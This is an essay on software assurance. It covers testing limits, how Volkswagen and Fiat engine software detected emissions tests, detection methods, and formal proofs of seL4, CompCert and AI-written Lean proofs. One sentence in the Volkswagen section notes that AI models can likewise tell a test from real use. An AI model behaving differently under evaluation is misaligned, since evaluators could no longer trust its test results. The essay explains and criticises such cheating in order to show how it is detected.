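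Cheap computing has helped more. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back after 20 years and noted that engineers could now simulate very long periods of operation. The limit then becomes doubt about the test equipment, especially the oracle, which is how testers know the right answer. At a billion runs a second, three billion tests of the benefit-cap program take three seconds, enough to support a claim of fewer than one wrong payment in a billion. But the tester needs three billion right answers to compare the results with. If a second program supplies those answers, it joins the trusted base and may share a mistake with the first.

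Faster testing saves the most time for systems that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and testers can try one every tenth of a second, they could reach the ten-hour-flight target in 1.3 years. A flight-control system already receives about ten inputs every second, so testing at that rate would save no time.

Proof can also reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) considers a program that an automatic prover has shown to be correct on most of its inputs. Any failure must come from the remaining inputs, so testers need to sample only those. If real inputs fall in this unresolved region with probability w, the number of clean tests needed for a target failure rate τ drops from 3/τ to 3w/τ. With a target of one in a billion, 3 billion tests become 3 million if the prover leaves one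 input in a thousand unresolved, and 3,000 if it leaves one in a million. The paper's tool, DiSE, combines proof and testing, and it obtained an exact failure rate for 59 of 126 small programs from a software-verification competition. The calculation assumes that testers know how often each kind of input occurs in real use, which most have to estimate.

Regulators have mostly dealt with the gap by accepting a substitute for proof. Littlewood and Strigini recalled once summing up DO-178B, the aviation software standard, as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, settling for an insufficient substitute. Some people called that summary a caricature. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini saw the requirements getting stricter without matching progress in checking them. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail no more than once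 in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

In 2007, a National Research Council committee called claims of extraordinary dependability based on following a prescribed process "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible", according to the National Academies' summary. But it also called the record of aircraft software excellent, and thought a strong safety culture was probably a large part of the reason. Software can evidently be much safer than testing can show, but nobody can tell in advance which software will be.

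The committee would still not call any software dependable without extensive tests, even after a mathematical proof, because a test exercises the whole system while a proof has to make assumptions about the hardware, the surroundings and the operators. Tests are also a good way to find faults, as random testing of compilers has shown. But people are wrong to treat finding no faults as a measurement of a very low probability of failure.

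### When the tests do not resemble real use

All this arithmetic depends on the trials being a fair sample of what the system will meet in use, and on the system not behaving differently because someone is testing it.

The first is hard to satisfy even when everyone acts in good faith. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the setting in which it runs. The same operating system can fail at very different rates at two sites, and they knew of no way to use a result from one setting to predict reliability in another. The guidance software that brought down Ariane 5 had a clean record on a different rocket.

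Test records can also omit information needed to judge safety. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which either allows each movement that the driving software proposes or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous movement. If it makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two of each kind, but the log records only the total number of failures, an assessor cannot tell how many were dangerous movements that the monitor allowed. Salako and Muhammad show that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively.

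It can be difficult even to tell which decisions were wrong. If the car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, and someone has to simulate what would have happened otherwise. Successive decisions on the same stretch of road also tend to be similar, so 50,000 decisions provide less evidence than 50,000 independent trials.

Testing a program on a fair sample of ordinary use also gives little evidence of how it will perform when people try to exploit a fault. If hardly anyone claims exactly 1,234,567 cents, the benefit-cap program with the rogue line could easily meet a target of one wrong payment in a billion. But a claimant who knew about the line could file for that amount every month.

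### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

The second assumption, that a system behaves the same way under test as in use, failed in millions of diesel cars. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software to pass its emissions tests. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx) when driven on the road.

A standard emissions test is easy to recognise because the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a set schedule of speeds. The American city test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Regulators publish the schedule so that any laboratory can repeat the test and compare cars fairly, which means carmakers can read it too.

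Volkswagen had a reason to want its cars to behave differently on the road than in the test. One way to cut NOx is to feed some of the exhaust back into the engine, but this makes more soot, which clogs a filter. New York's attorney general alleged that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, when the rules required 120,000. Another way is to inject a urea solution into the exhaust, but then the owner has to keep a tank of it filled.

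In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) worked out the mechanism from the engine computer's firmware (its stored software) and from technical documents by Bosch, which made the computer. When the engine starts, the software checks the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures and the air pressure. The limits are so wide (−50 to 140 °C for the temperatures) that almost every start meets them. The software then sets a flag that stands for "test", and the engine begins in its clean mode.

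The software then tracks the time since the car first exceeded a set speed and the distance the car has covered. For each stored profile, it holds two curves that give the smallest and largest distance that fit the profile at each moment. If the car's distance falls outside this range, the software rules that profile out for the rest of the trip. Once it has ruled out every profile, it clears the flag and the engine changes to its road settings. The flag stays off until the engine next starts.

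The stored profiles follow the official test cycles closely. According to *Verification, Testing, and Runtime Monitoring of Automotive Exhaust Emissions* (Hermanns, Biewer and colleagues, 2018), a driver of one 2013 Volkswagen Sharan who followed the European cycle 5 km/h too slowly would have turned off the clean mode in less than three minutes. By then the car would have been at most about 250 metres behind schedule.

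Bosch calls the flag the "customer-specific acoustic condition" in its documents, and the customer is Volkswagen. Other parts of the engine software use it to choose between two sets of values that control, for example, how much fuel is injected or how much exhaust is fed back into the engine. Contag and colleagues found no sign that carmakers had written any of the code. Bosch wrote it, and Volkswagen supplied the settings, including the curves.

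The mechanism became more elaborate over the years. The documents the researchers obtained show no distance curves before 2007, then five pairs, and seven by 2009. Later firmware had ten. Some of the newer profiles were much looser, and one matched ten test cycles, so ordinary drives would have stayed inside it more often. For the looser profiles, the software also checked the steering wheel. If the driver held it more than 20 degrees from the centre for over a second, the software ruled the profile out, because drivers don't steer a car on test rollers. The four firmware images with this check seem to date from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen.

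A device like this can safely treat an ordinary trip as a test, because the car merely runs clean for a while. It only has to avoid treating a test as an ordinary trip, and for that it needs just one reliable sign that no test is under way. In its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995, General Motors used a much cruder sign, which was that the air conditioning was on. Laboratories then tested cars with it off. When it was on, the engine computer enriched the fuel mixture to cure a stalling problem, but this pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit, and GM paid an $11 million fine.

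The rule of three cannot help against software that recognises the test. If a laboratory repeated the official cycle three billion times without a failure, the rule would correctly put the failure rate on that cycle below one in a billion, but this would reveal nothing about how the car behaves on the road. Evaluators face the same difficulty with AI models that can tell a test from real use.

Contag and colleagues also looked at the Fiat 500X, which had a simpler arrangement. Its exhaust system traps NOx in a catalyst and has to purge it regularly, which uses extra fuel. Bosch's document for the car describes two parallel sets of rules for starting a purge, one labelled "real driving" and the other "homologation", meaning official approval. The homologation rules can start a purge only during the first 1,600 seconds after the engine starts, and only until the car has burned 1.3 litres of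 fuel. After that, only the less frequent "real driving" purges remain. The European test of the time lasted 1,180 seconds, so it would have ended seven minutes before the time limit. Fiat Chrysler had denied in February 2016 that its diesels could detect a test, and had not acknowledged a defeat device when the study appeared. A timer does not strictly detect a test, which may explain why the denial was so specific.

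### Counting defeat devices in firmware

To find out how common the Volkswagen design was, Contag and colleagues built a tool called CurveDiff, which analyses firmware without running it. Most of the firmware came from Volkswagen's online portal for repair shops, and the rest from enthusiasts who modify their cars' engine software.

The engine computer's operating system has a standard routine that looks up a value on a stored curve. CurveDiff first finds this routine and every call to it in the firmware. It then looks for pairs of calls that use the same input (the time) but different curves, where the firmware checks that a third number lies between the two results. Such a pair looks like the lower and upper limits on distance. The tool extracts the two curves, converts the speeds in the published test cycles into distances, and compares the two. It ignores the last tenth of each cycle,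 because some firmware went back to road settings just before the end, when the effect on the measured emissions would have been too small to notice.

Published counts from this study differ. Contag and colleagues ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware images. It ran out of time on 20, and the software that translates the machine code failed on 19, leaving 924. (Their introduction gives 926 and does not explain the difference.) CurveDiff found the curve checks in 406 of these, or 44 per cent, and the researchers called them potential defeat devices. In 73 of the 406, every pair of curves was set to values that no trip could satisfy, so the code could not recognise any test. The other 333 had at least one working profile. Hermanns and colleagues later reported 333 defeat devices in 963 images, which combines the stricter count of devices with the number of images before any failures.

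The best figure for firmware that could recognise a test is 333 of 924 images, or 36 per cent. Recognising a test is harmless unless the engine then behaves differently, so Contag and colleagues also checked one of the affected systems, which feeds exhaust back into the engine. The test-detection flag could influence that system in at least 268 images, and in 247 of those the settings differed between the two modes. These figures count software versions, and the study does not show how many cars ran each one. The researchers analysed whatever images they could get, so the percentages may not hold for Volkswagen's firmware in general.

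CurveDiff took less than two minutes per image on average, at least a hundred times faster than a session on the rollers. It also needed no cooperation from the manufacturer, although the researchers relied on leaked documents to learn what to look for. But it recognises only one design, so it would pass the Fiat, and a carmaker could avoid detection by checking engine load, rather than distance, against a stored profile. A clean result from such a tool shows that one known method of cheating is absent, but the car may use another.

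### Robust cleanness

Hermanns and colleagues treat defeat devices as a kind of software doping. Software is doped if its maker has hidden a function in it that intentionally favours some party against the interests of the user or of society. They also count printers that reject another company's ink. This definition depends on the maker's intent, which no test can measure, so they instead use a property of behaviour that they call robust cleanness. For a car, this means that a small change in how someone drives should not cause a large change in emissions.

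To make this precise, the parties first agree on a set of standard inputs, such as the official test cycles. They also choose a way of measuring the distance between two inputs, d_In, and between two outputs, d_Out. Finally they set two thresholds, κᵢ for inputs and κₒ for outputs. A program P is robustly clean if the following holds for every standard input i, every other input i′ and every moment k:

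if d_In(i, i′) ≤ κᵢ at every moment up to k, then d_Out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ κₒ at moment k.

A real engine may respond slightly differently each time it repeats the same drive, so the full definition compares sets of possible outputs. Every output possible on either drive must have a counterpart within κₒ on the other. Once a drive has differed from the standard one by more than κᵢ, this requirement no longer applies.

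Without the rogue line, changing the claim in the benefit-cap program by one cent changes the payment by at most one cent, so the program is robustly clean with both thresholds set to one cent. Suppose the cap is 100,000 cents and the standard inputs include a claim of 1,234,566. The version with the rogue line pays 100,000 cents on that claim but 1,234,567 when the claim is one cent higher, so it is not robustly clean with those thresholds. A tester would still have to think of trying the neighbouring amount, but the definition at least narrows the search to amounts near the standard inputs.

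Engineers with access to the code can check the property by computer, but they need a tool that can compare runs, because the property concerns pairs of them. Hermanns and colleagues report verifying a toy program and detecting a doped version of it. Carmakers keep their engine software secret, however, so the definition is more practical as a guide for tests from outside. The tester makes up a drive that stays within κᵢ of the official cycle and compares the emissions.

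They tried this on a Nissan NV200 Evalia, a diesel approved under the old European test cycle, the NEDC. They added 5·sin(0.5t) km/h to the official speed at each second t, so that the car sped up and slowed down slightly every 12 or 13 seconds. They set κᵢ at 15 km/h and κₒ at 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, a generous allowance given that the legal limit for total NOx was 80. A human driver cannot follow either speed curve perfectly, so they recorded both drives and confirmed that the speeds never differed by more than 14 km/h. The car emitted 3.24 times as much NOx on the modified drive as on the standard one, an increase of 404 mg/km, which is more than twice κₒ.

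Hermanns and colleagues call this an indication of doped software, which seems a fair description, but it does not prove intent. Their figures imply that the car emitted about 180 mg/km even on the standard cycle, more than double the limit, so some of the problem may have been poor or worn equipment. The test does establish that the official result was not a reliable guide to emissions on a drive so similar to the standard cycle that no motorist would notice the difference.

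The method has two problems. First, an algorithm can in principle generate a complete set of tests, but the set may be infinite, and some of its drives would need impossible acceleration. Hermanns and colleagues were still designing their tests by hand in 2018. Second, the thresholds would presumably be public if regulators adopted them, so a manufacturer could keep the clean mode on for any drive within κᵢ of an official cycle and turn it off beyond that. The method would also miss the Fiat's timer, because a modified NEDC still ends after 1,180 seconds.

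### Testing on the road

The EU took a more direct approach and moved part of the test out of the laboratory. In 2017 it replaced the NEDC with a more realistic laboratory cycle and began to phase in on-road tests called Real Driving Emissions. In these tests, a technician attaches a portable measuring unit to the car's exhaust, and someone drives the car on public roads on a working day.

The rules that Hermanns and colleagues describe, as they stood in 2018, set limits on what counted as a valid trip but did not prescribe a route or a speed at each second. Town, country and motorway driving each had to cover at least 16 km and make up roughly a third of the distance. The driver had to spend between 6 and 30 per cent of the town section standing still, and at least five minutes above 100 km/h on the motorway. The trip could last no more than two hours. The air temperature had to be between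 −7 and 35 °C and the altitude no higher than 1,300 metres. A formula combining speed and acceleration excluded driving that was too aggressive or too timid.

Road tests remove the simplest way of cheating, because software cannot store a trip that nobody has planned yet. But the limits on valid test conditions are public, and engine software can detect the temperature. A car that cleaned its exhaust between −7 and 35 °C but not in colder weather would pass every valid road test. The NOx limit was also looser on the road, at 168 mg/km for the cars it covered, compared with 80 mg/km in the laboratory.

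The portable units cost around $250,000, and the software that decides whether a trip was valid is usually proprietary, so outsiders have to trust it too. Hermanns and colleagues wrote the trip rules in a formal language and generated a program from them that checks trips automatically. They then built a version for about $100, using a hobbyist's computer that reads the NOx sensor already fitted to many newer diesels.

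The researchers tried the $100 device on an Audi A7 from a model already known to reduce its urea injection when the tank was running low. On a road trip with a full tank, the car emitted 68 mg/km, which would have satisfied even the laboratory limit. With the tank almost empty, it emitted 187 mg/km. The car was approved before the road limits came in, so it broke no road rule. A road test with a full tank would have given it a good result, and an official tester has no reason to start with an almost empty one. As the researchers acknowledge, the device works only if the carmaker's sensor gives true readings.

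Cheap monitors could still give a far better sample of real use than a handful of planned official trips if thousands of owners drove with them in every season. A manufacturer would find it difficult to anticipate all of those journeys. Someone would have to collect the data and check that owners had not tampered with it.

Reading the software remains the surest way to find out what a car does when nobody is measuring. Felix Domke, a co-author of the 2017 firmware study, kept doing so for a decade. *10 years of Dieselgate*, a talk he gave with Karsten Burger, who acts as an expert in court cases, describes the engine software of dozens of vehicles. They gave it at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, where Domke had first presented the Volkswagen mechanism in 2015, expecting that to be the end of the matter. Since then, when he has found what the two call "interesting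 logic" in an engine computer, courts have more often than not ended up treating it as a defeat device.

This suggests that the practice went well beyond the one design that CurveDiff could detect, but it does not mean that most diesel cars cheated. Domke and Burger give no total for the engines examined or for those that did not cheat, and people are more likely to take apart the software of a car they already suspect. Once the logic was found, Burger still had to explain it in reports that would stand up in court, although the software's makers never meant the public to understand it.

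## Mathematical proof that a program meets its specification

A software maker can write down what a program must do and prove that every possible run complies. Outsiders then don't have to work out what the program does, as Domke and Burger did with engine software years after the cars had left the factory. The American computer scientist Robert Floyd published a method for such proofs in 1967, and the British computer scientist Tony Hoare developed it further in 1969. Industry hardly used it before the late 1980s. Researchers explained in 1997 that proof added to development costs, the mathematics was difficult and the tools were inadequate. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a National Academies study of software for the US military, repeats that explanation. Costs and tools have improved most since 1997.

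### Proving the benefit-cap program

Hoare's method attaches two statements to a piece of code. If the precondition is true before the code runs, the postcondition must be true when it finishes. The core of the benefit-cap program is one line, in which ":=" means "store this value":

if claim ≤ cap then pay := claim else pay := cap

The precondition is that the claim and the cap are whole numbers between 0 and 2^32 − 1. The postcondition is the program's specification in symbols:

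pay ≤ claim, and pay ≤ cap, and (pay = claim or pay = cap)

The proof works backwards from the postcondition. A statement about pay is true after "pay := claim" if the same statement, with "claim" in place of "pay", was true before. The first branch is therefore correct if

claim ≤ claim, and claim ≤ cap, and (claim = claim or claim = cap)

The first and last parts are true of any numbers. The middle part is the test that sent the computer into this branch. For the second branch, the same substitution gives

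cap ≤ claim, and cap ≤ cap, and (cap = claim or cap = cap)

Here the last two parts are always true. The computer takes this branch only when "claim ≤ cap" is false, so the claim is larger than the cap and the first part is true as well. Every run takes one branch or the other, so these few lines cover all 2^64 pairs of inputs.

The rogue line would add a third branch, which pays a claim of 1,234,567 cents in full. Proving that branch correct would require showing that 1,234,567 ≤ cap. Nothing in the program guarantees this, so the proof would fail at that line.

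A proof also has to use the computer's arithmetic, which differs from ordinary arithmetic. Suppose a programmer subtracts the cap from the claim and pays the cap if the result is above zero. With ordinary whole numbers, this version could be proved correct. But if the computer uses 32-bit numbers that can't be negative, a result below zero wraps round to the top of the range. Subtracting a cap of 100,000 cents from a claim of 50,000 then gives 4,294,917,296, so the program pays the household 100,000 cents, twice what it claimed.

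Suppose the office uses a loop to add up a month's payments, one household at a time. The loop may run ten times or ten million, so nobody can check each pass separately. The prover instead looks for an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that every pass keeps true. One invariant here is that the total so far is at most the cap multiplied by the number of households counted. Before the first pass, both amounts are zero. Each pass counts one more household and adds one payment, which the earlier proof limits to the cap. The invariant is therefore still true at the end, however many households there are. (The total needs more than 32 bits, or it will overflow after about 43,000 payments of 100,000 cents.) In large proofs, finding and proving invariants is most of the work.

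### Why no tool can check every program

Turing and Rice showed that no tool can check every program against its specification.

Suppose a tool H could decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if H outputs that it will stop, and stops if H outputs that it will not. H is wrong in both cases, so no such tool can exist.

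The same limit applies to overpayment. Take any program Q, and write a benefits program that first runs Q and then ignores the cap. This program overpays only if Q stops. A tool that could detect overpayment in every program would therefore also reveal whether Q stops, which no tool can do in general. Rice's theorem generalises this argument. (A real computer has finite memory, so a tool could in principle go through all its possible states, but one kilobyte of memory already has 2^8192 of them.)

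Any automatic tool must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer, give up or run forever. The National Academies point out that tools that examine code without running it raise false alarms and miss real faults. But the limit applies to finding a proof, and a finished proof can always be checked, because each step either follows from the rules of logic or does not.

Programmers can also avoid much of the difficulty by writing programs that are easy to prove correct. For many years SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada for critical systems, left out pointers, which are variables that hold the address of other data, and gave programs no way to request more memory while running. Programmers had to fix the size of all data in advance, and a tool could then confirm that the program never read outside its own data or ran out of memory.

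The team that built seL4, an operating-system kernel, accepted similar restrictions. A kernel has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe how they wrote the kernel in C without several of the language's more convenient features. If a device can interrupt the kernel at any moment, the prover has to show at every point in the code that the interruption will not damage work in progress, so seL4 keeps interrupts off most of the time and checks for waiting ones at a few chosen places. The team found repeatedly that designing for proof led to a simpler and better kernel. Existing software is seldom designed this way, which is why it is so hard to prove anything about old code.

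### From an abstract model to machine code

The specification of the benefit-cap program is about as long as the program. A kernel is much further removed from any description that people can easily read, so provers connect the two in stages. One description of a system refines another if the second allows everything the first can do.

The proof of seL4 connected three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what the kernel does in response to each request, the executable specification adds how the kernel does it, and the C code is the program itself. For example, when the kernel chooses which task to run next, the abstract specification lets it pick any task that is ready, or none. The executable specification has it pick the ready task with the highest priority, and describes the queues that hold the tasks. The C code lays out those queues in memory.

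To prove refinement, the team defined when a state of the lower description matches a state of the upper one. For example, an ordered list in memory might match an unordered set of the same tasks. They then showed that if two states match before an operation, every result the lower description allows matches a result the upper one allows. States that match at the start therefore match after every operation. The refinements between successive stages also combine, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

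Anyone who wants to know whether seL4 has some property can therefore study the abstract specification, which is about a third as long as the C code, and apply the answer to the code itself. (This works for any property that Hoare's method can express, which excludes some security properties.)

In 2009 the proof stopped at the C code, so the team had to assume that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, made no mistakes. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, later reported a proof that the machine code correctly carries out the C code. According to the blog microkerneldude, this removed the risk of a faulty or sabotaged compiler, as well as the risk that the compiler and kernel developers had understood C differently.

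### Proof assistants and solvers

The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Lean. A person writes the proof as a series of steps, many of which tell the software to try a standard technique. The software works out the details and checks them against a small set of logical rules. A person can prove very difficult theorems this way, but it takes skill and patience.

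Other tools leave most of the search to automatic solvers. Such a tool generates verification conditions from the program and its specification, which are statements that together imply the program is correct. For the benefit-cap program, one of them is "if claim > cap, then cap ≤ claim". The solver looks for numbers that make the condition false. If it can show that there are none, the condition holds. If it finds some, the programmer gets them as a counterexample. For the version with the rogue line, this could be a claim of 1,234,567 cents with a cap of 100,000.

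Solvers save a great deal of labour, but they can run out of time on a condition that is true. The National Academies describe "proof instability", in which a harmless change, such as renaming a variable, makes a previously successful proof fail. A solver is also a large program, and it becomes part of the trusted base unless it produces a proof that a small, separate checker can confirm.

### The seL4 kernel

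seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, which is close to machine code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the original proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and left out the code that starts the kernel up. The proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or roughly 3,500 printed pages. It included more than 150 invariants, and each of them had to hold throughout the kernel.

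Klein and colleagues proved that, if their assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash or get stuck in an endless loop, and no malformed request from another program can subvert it. In 2009 they assumed that the compiler, the assembly and start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware all worked correctly. The proof makes no assumptions about how other programs on the machine behave.

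The project also produced a rare count of the defects that proof finds in code already in use. Student projects and a conversion to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its proof started in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. Most were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification, or places that somebody had forgotten to update. In one case, the hardware reported "no interrupt waiting" as 255, but the code checked for zero. Many of these defects could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proof, because a determined testing campaign would have found more than 16. But the executable specification had already been tested fairly thoroughly, and a surprisingly large share of the bugs that proof found there were also simple typing mistakes.

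Proved software need not be slow. On the same circuit board, passing a message between programs took 224 processor cycles in seL4 and 206 in a hand-tuned rival kernel. The code for this fast route in seL4 had not yet been proved in 2009, but the team proved it later. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines. In a US defence research programme, a small drone running seL4 withstood a team of hired attackers.

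### Air traffic control and Amazon's permissions

iFACTS, which controllers have used to manage air traffic over the United Kingdom since 2011, may be the largest system that anyone has formally proved. It predicts the paths of aircraft and warns of conflicts between them. It has 250,000 lines of code, nearly 30 times as many as seL4, and its builders, Altran UK, started work in 2006. They proved that the software does not fail with run-time errors such as dividing by zero, that it stays within its memory, and that it behaves as specified.

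A proof as laborious as seL4's would have been infeasible for a system as large as iFACTS. Altran wrote iFACTS in SPARK, and the automatic prover processed more than 150,000 verification conditions in about three hours. In the 1990s, on a SPARK system for landing helicopters on ships, the prover had needed hours or days for one part of the program. SPARK's restrictions also made the iFACTS team settle questions that users might have left open, such as the largest number of aircraft the system would ever have to handle.

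Companies can replace old software with a new, proved program instead of trying to prove the old code. Amazon did this in 2024 with the authorization engine that decides, more than a billion times a second, whether a customer's policies allow a program to use something in Amazon's cloud. Its engineers spent four years writing a new engine in Dafny, a language whose tools generate verification conditions for a solver. They then translated it into Java that colleagues who had never used Dafny could read. The new engine answers three times as fast as the old Java one.

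Customers relied on the old engine's behaviour, so the new specification had to describe it exactly, and no proof could confirm that it did. The engineers therefore ran both engines on 10^15 real requests, about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests a second, and compared the answers. Earlier tests of this kind had revealed errors in the specification.

### Testing compilers against each other

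In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) also tested implementations, in this case compilers, against each other. Almost every critical system depends on a compiler, and a faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one.

The tool Csmith generated random C programs. Each program did some calculations and printed a number that depended on the final values of its variables. Csmith's developers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote suggested which. The difficulty was generating complicated programs that avoided all 191 kinds of operation the C standard leaves undefined, since compilers may legitimately treat these differently.

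In three years the researchers reported more than 325 new bugs in commercial compilers and in free ones such as GCC and LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others. One version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu compiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 so that it returned true. GCC's developers put 25 of the reported bugs in their most serious class, which blocks a release.

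One of the compilers was CompCert, which the French research institute INRIA first released in 2005. Xavier Leroy's team used Rocq to prove that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program does. Leroy estimated the work at about 42,000 lines of Rocq and three person-years. The proof covered the middle of the compiler, including the optimisations that make programs faster, but at first left out the front end, which reads the C text, and the last steps that produce a runnable file.

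Yang and colleagues found a handful of bugs in CompCert, all in its unverified parts, and some of them silently produced wrong code. They found none in its middle stages, where every other compiler they tested had bugs. By early 2011 they had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and the latest version at that time was the only compiler in which they could not find a wrong-code error with Csmith. The National Academies wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a bug in CompCert's verified parts.

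This is strong evidence that such a proof removes the faults it is meant to remove. The researchers ran the same tests on every compiler and had good reason to look for failures. The total bug counts are less informative, because GCC and LLVM are much larger than CompCert and optimise more aggressively, which creates more opportunities for bugs, and the researchers did not measure bugs per line. The bugs in CompCert itself are better evidence, since they appeared only in parts the proof did not cover, although reading C text and optimising code are different tasks.

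Csmith's test programs contained no fractional numbers, text strings or recursion (functions that call themselves), so six years of clean runs are little evidence of how CompCert handles those. Testing is also still necessary, because only testing found the faults in the unproved parts. A proved compiler would translate the rogue line in the benefit-cap program as faithfully as the rest.

Some parts of CompCert that were originally unproved, including those that read C text, now have proofs. Airbus is among the companies that have adopted CompCert. seL4's maintainers also keep a set of functional tests, partly to cover code that the proof assumes is correct.

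### The cost of proof

The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, and the design and code took 2.2. Nine of the 20 went into general tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to need only six person-years of proof. For comparison, they cited a rule of thumb that certification at EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, costs $10,000 a line. That would have been $87 million for seL4, and they considered the resulting assurance far weaker than that of the proof.

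Changes to the kernel also take time to verify. One small feature took a day to design and write, and less than a week of work to prove. Another change altered under 5 per cent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. A developer that updates its software every week could hardly work this way.

Leonardo de Moura worked on proof tools at Microsoft before he created Lean. In *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, he recalls that proving software free of bugs cost ten times as much as building it, close to the ratio for seL4. Only critical areas such as cryptography could justify the expense. The National Academies observe that most of the people who carried out the well-known proofs had, or were working towards, a doctorate in a related field. They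 mostly chose software that was small, critical and heavily used, because it cost the least to prove and mistakes in it would do the most harm.

AI models have begun to do the part of the job that required those experts. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested ordinary language models on thousands of formal specifications, asking for a program and a proof that it met each one. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. In Dafny a solver does much of the reasoning, which may explain part of the gap. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the program already existed and only the proof was missing, the best success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Most of these programs were short, so the rates cannot be applied to something like a kernel.

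A larger case followed within months. In *Lean*, a talk from March, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in proof converted zlib, a widely used data compression library, from C into Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved it correct. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original, at every compression level. De Moura had not expected this to be possible yet.

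A program that stored the data without compressing it would also satisfy the theorem, so the evidence that the new version does zlib's job comes partly from the tests. The proof applies to the Lean version, but most devices run the C version. This is also only one success, and de Moura's talk does not give the number of failed attempts on other programs. Even so, the AI did alone what used to require a specialist, and a maker could have the AI redo the proof after each update.

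Mathematics gives a better idea of how far this can go. In 2026 dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, it took 11 days and 13 million lines. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant to lead people in doing the same. The mathematics was already known, as it usually is in proofs about software, so the work was to spell out every step for a machine.

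### Checking a proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. Its 17 million lines, written largely by an AI, would be poor evidence if people had to trust the AI. Reading them at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months, but the Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day.

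Buzzard had published a list of questions for such claims a week earlier, and Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* goes through the answers. The first question was whether the statement was the right one. Alpöge had not written it himself. It is a single line in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and specialists had checked it and the definitions behind it. The second was whether the code compiled, and dozens of people confirmed that it did. The third was whether the code proved that exact statement, and a separate tool compared the two and found that they matched.

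Buzzard's last question was whether the proof exploited a flaw in Lean, a reasonable worry because Lean's checker has had bugs. The checker is a small piece of software that applies only the basic rules of logic, so programmers can write their own versions. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Separately written programs do sometimes share mistakes, as the experiments on duplicate software showed. But two of the checkers that accepted the proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers also worked from a plain export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere with them.

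None of this required anyone to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude, or even to follow the argument. In ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the mathematician Daniel Litt calls the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and adds that no human understands it yet. The trusted base consists of the statement, the checkers and the computers that ran them. Checking also took little effort, as the National Research Council wanted for assurance cases, and one of the checkers went through the whole proof in 28 minutes on a powerful computer. A regulator could check a proof about a benefits program in the same way, even if the proof came from the vendor's AI.

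People still have to judge whether the formal statement being proved says what was intended. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Superinteressante reports that the proof passed independent checkers, but that mathematicians were still debating whether the theorem it proves answers the original question. Mathematicians had agreed on that question long before anyone tried to answer it. By contrast, the seL4 team had to write its own abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, and a benefits office would usually receive its specification from the maker of the program.

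## What a proof leaves out

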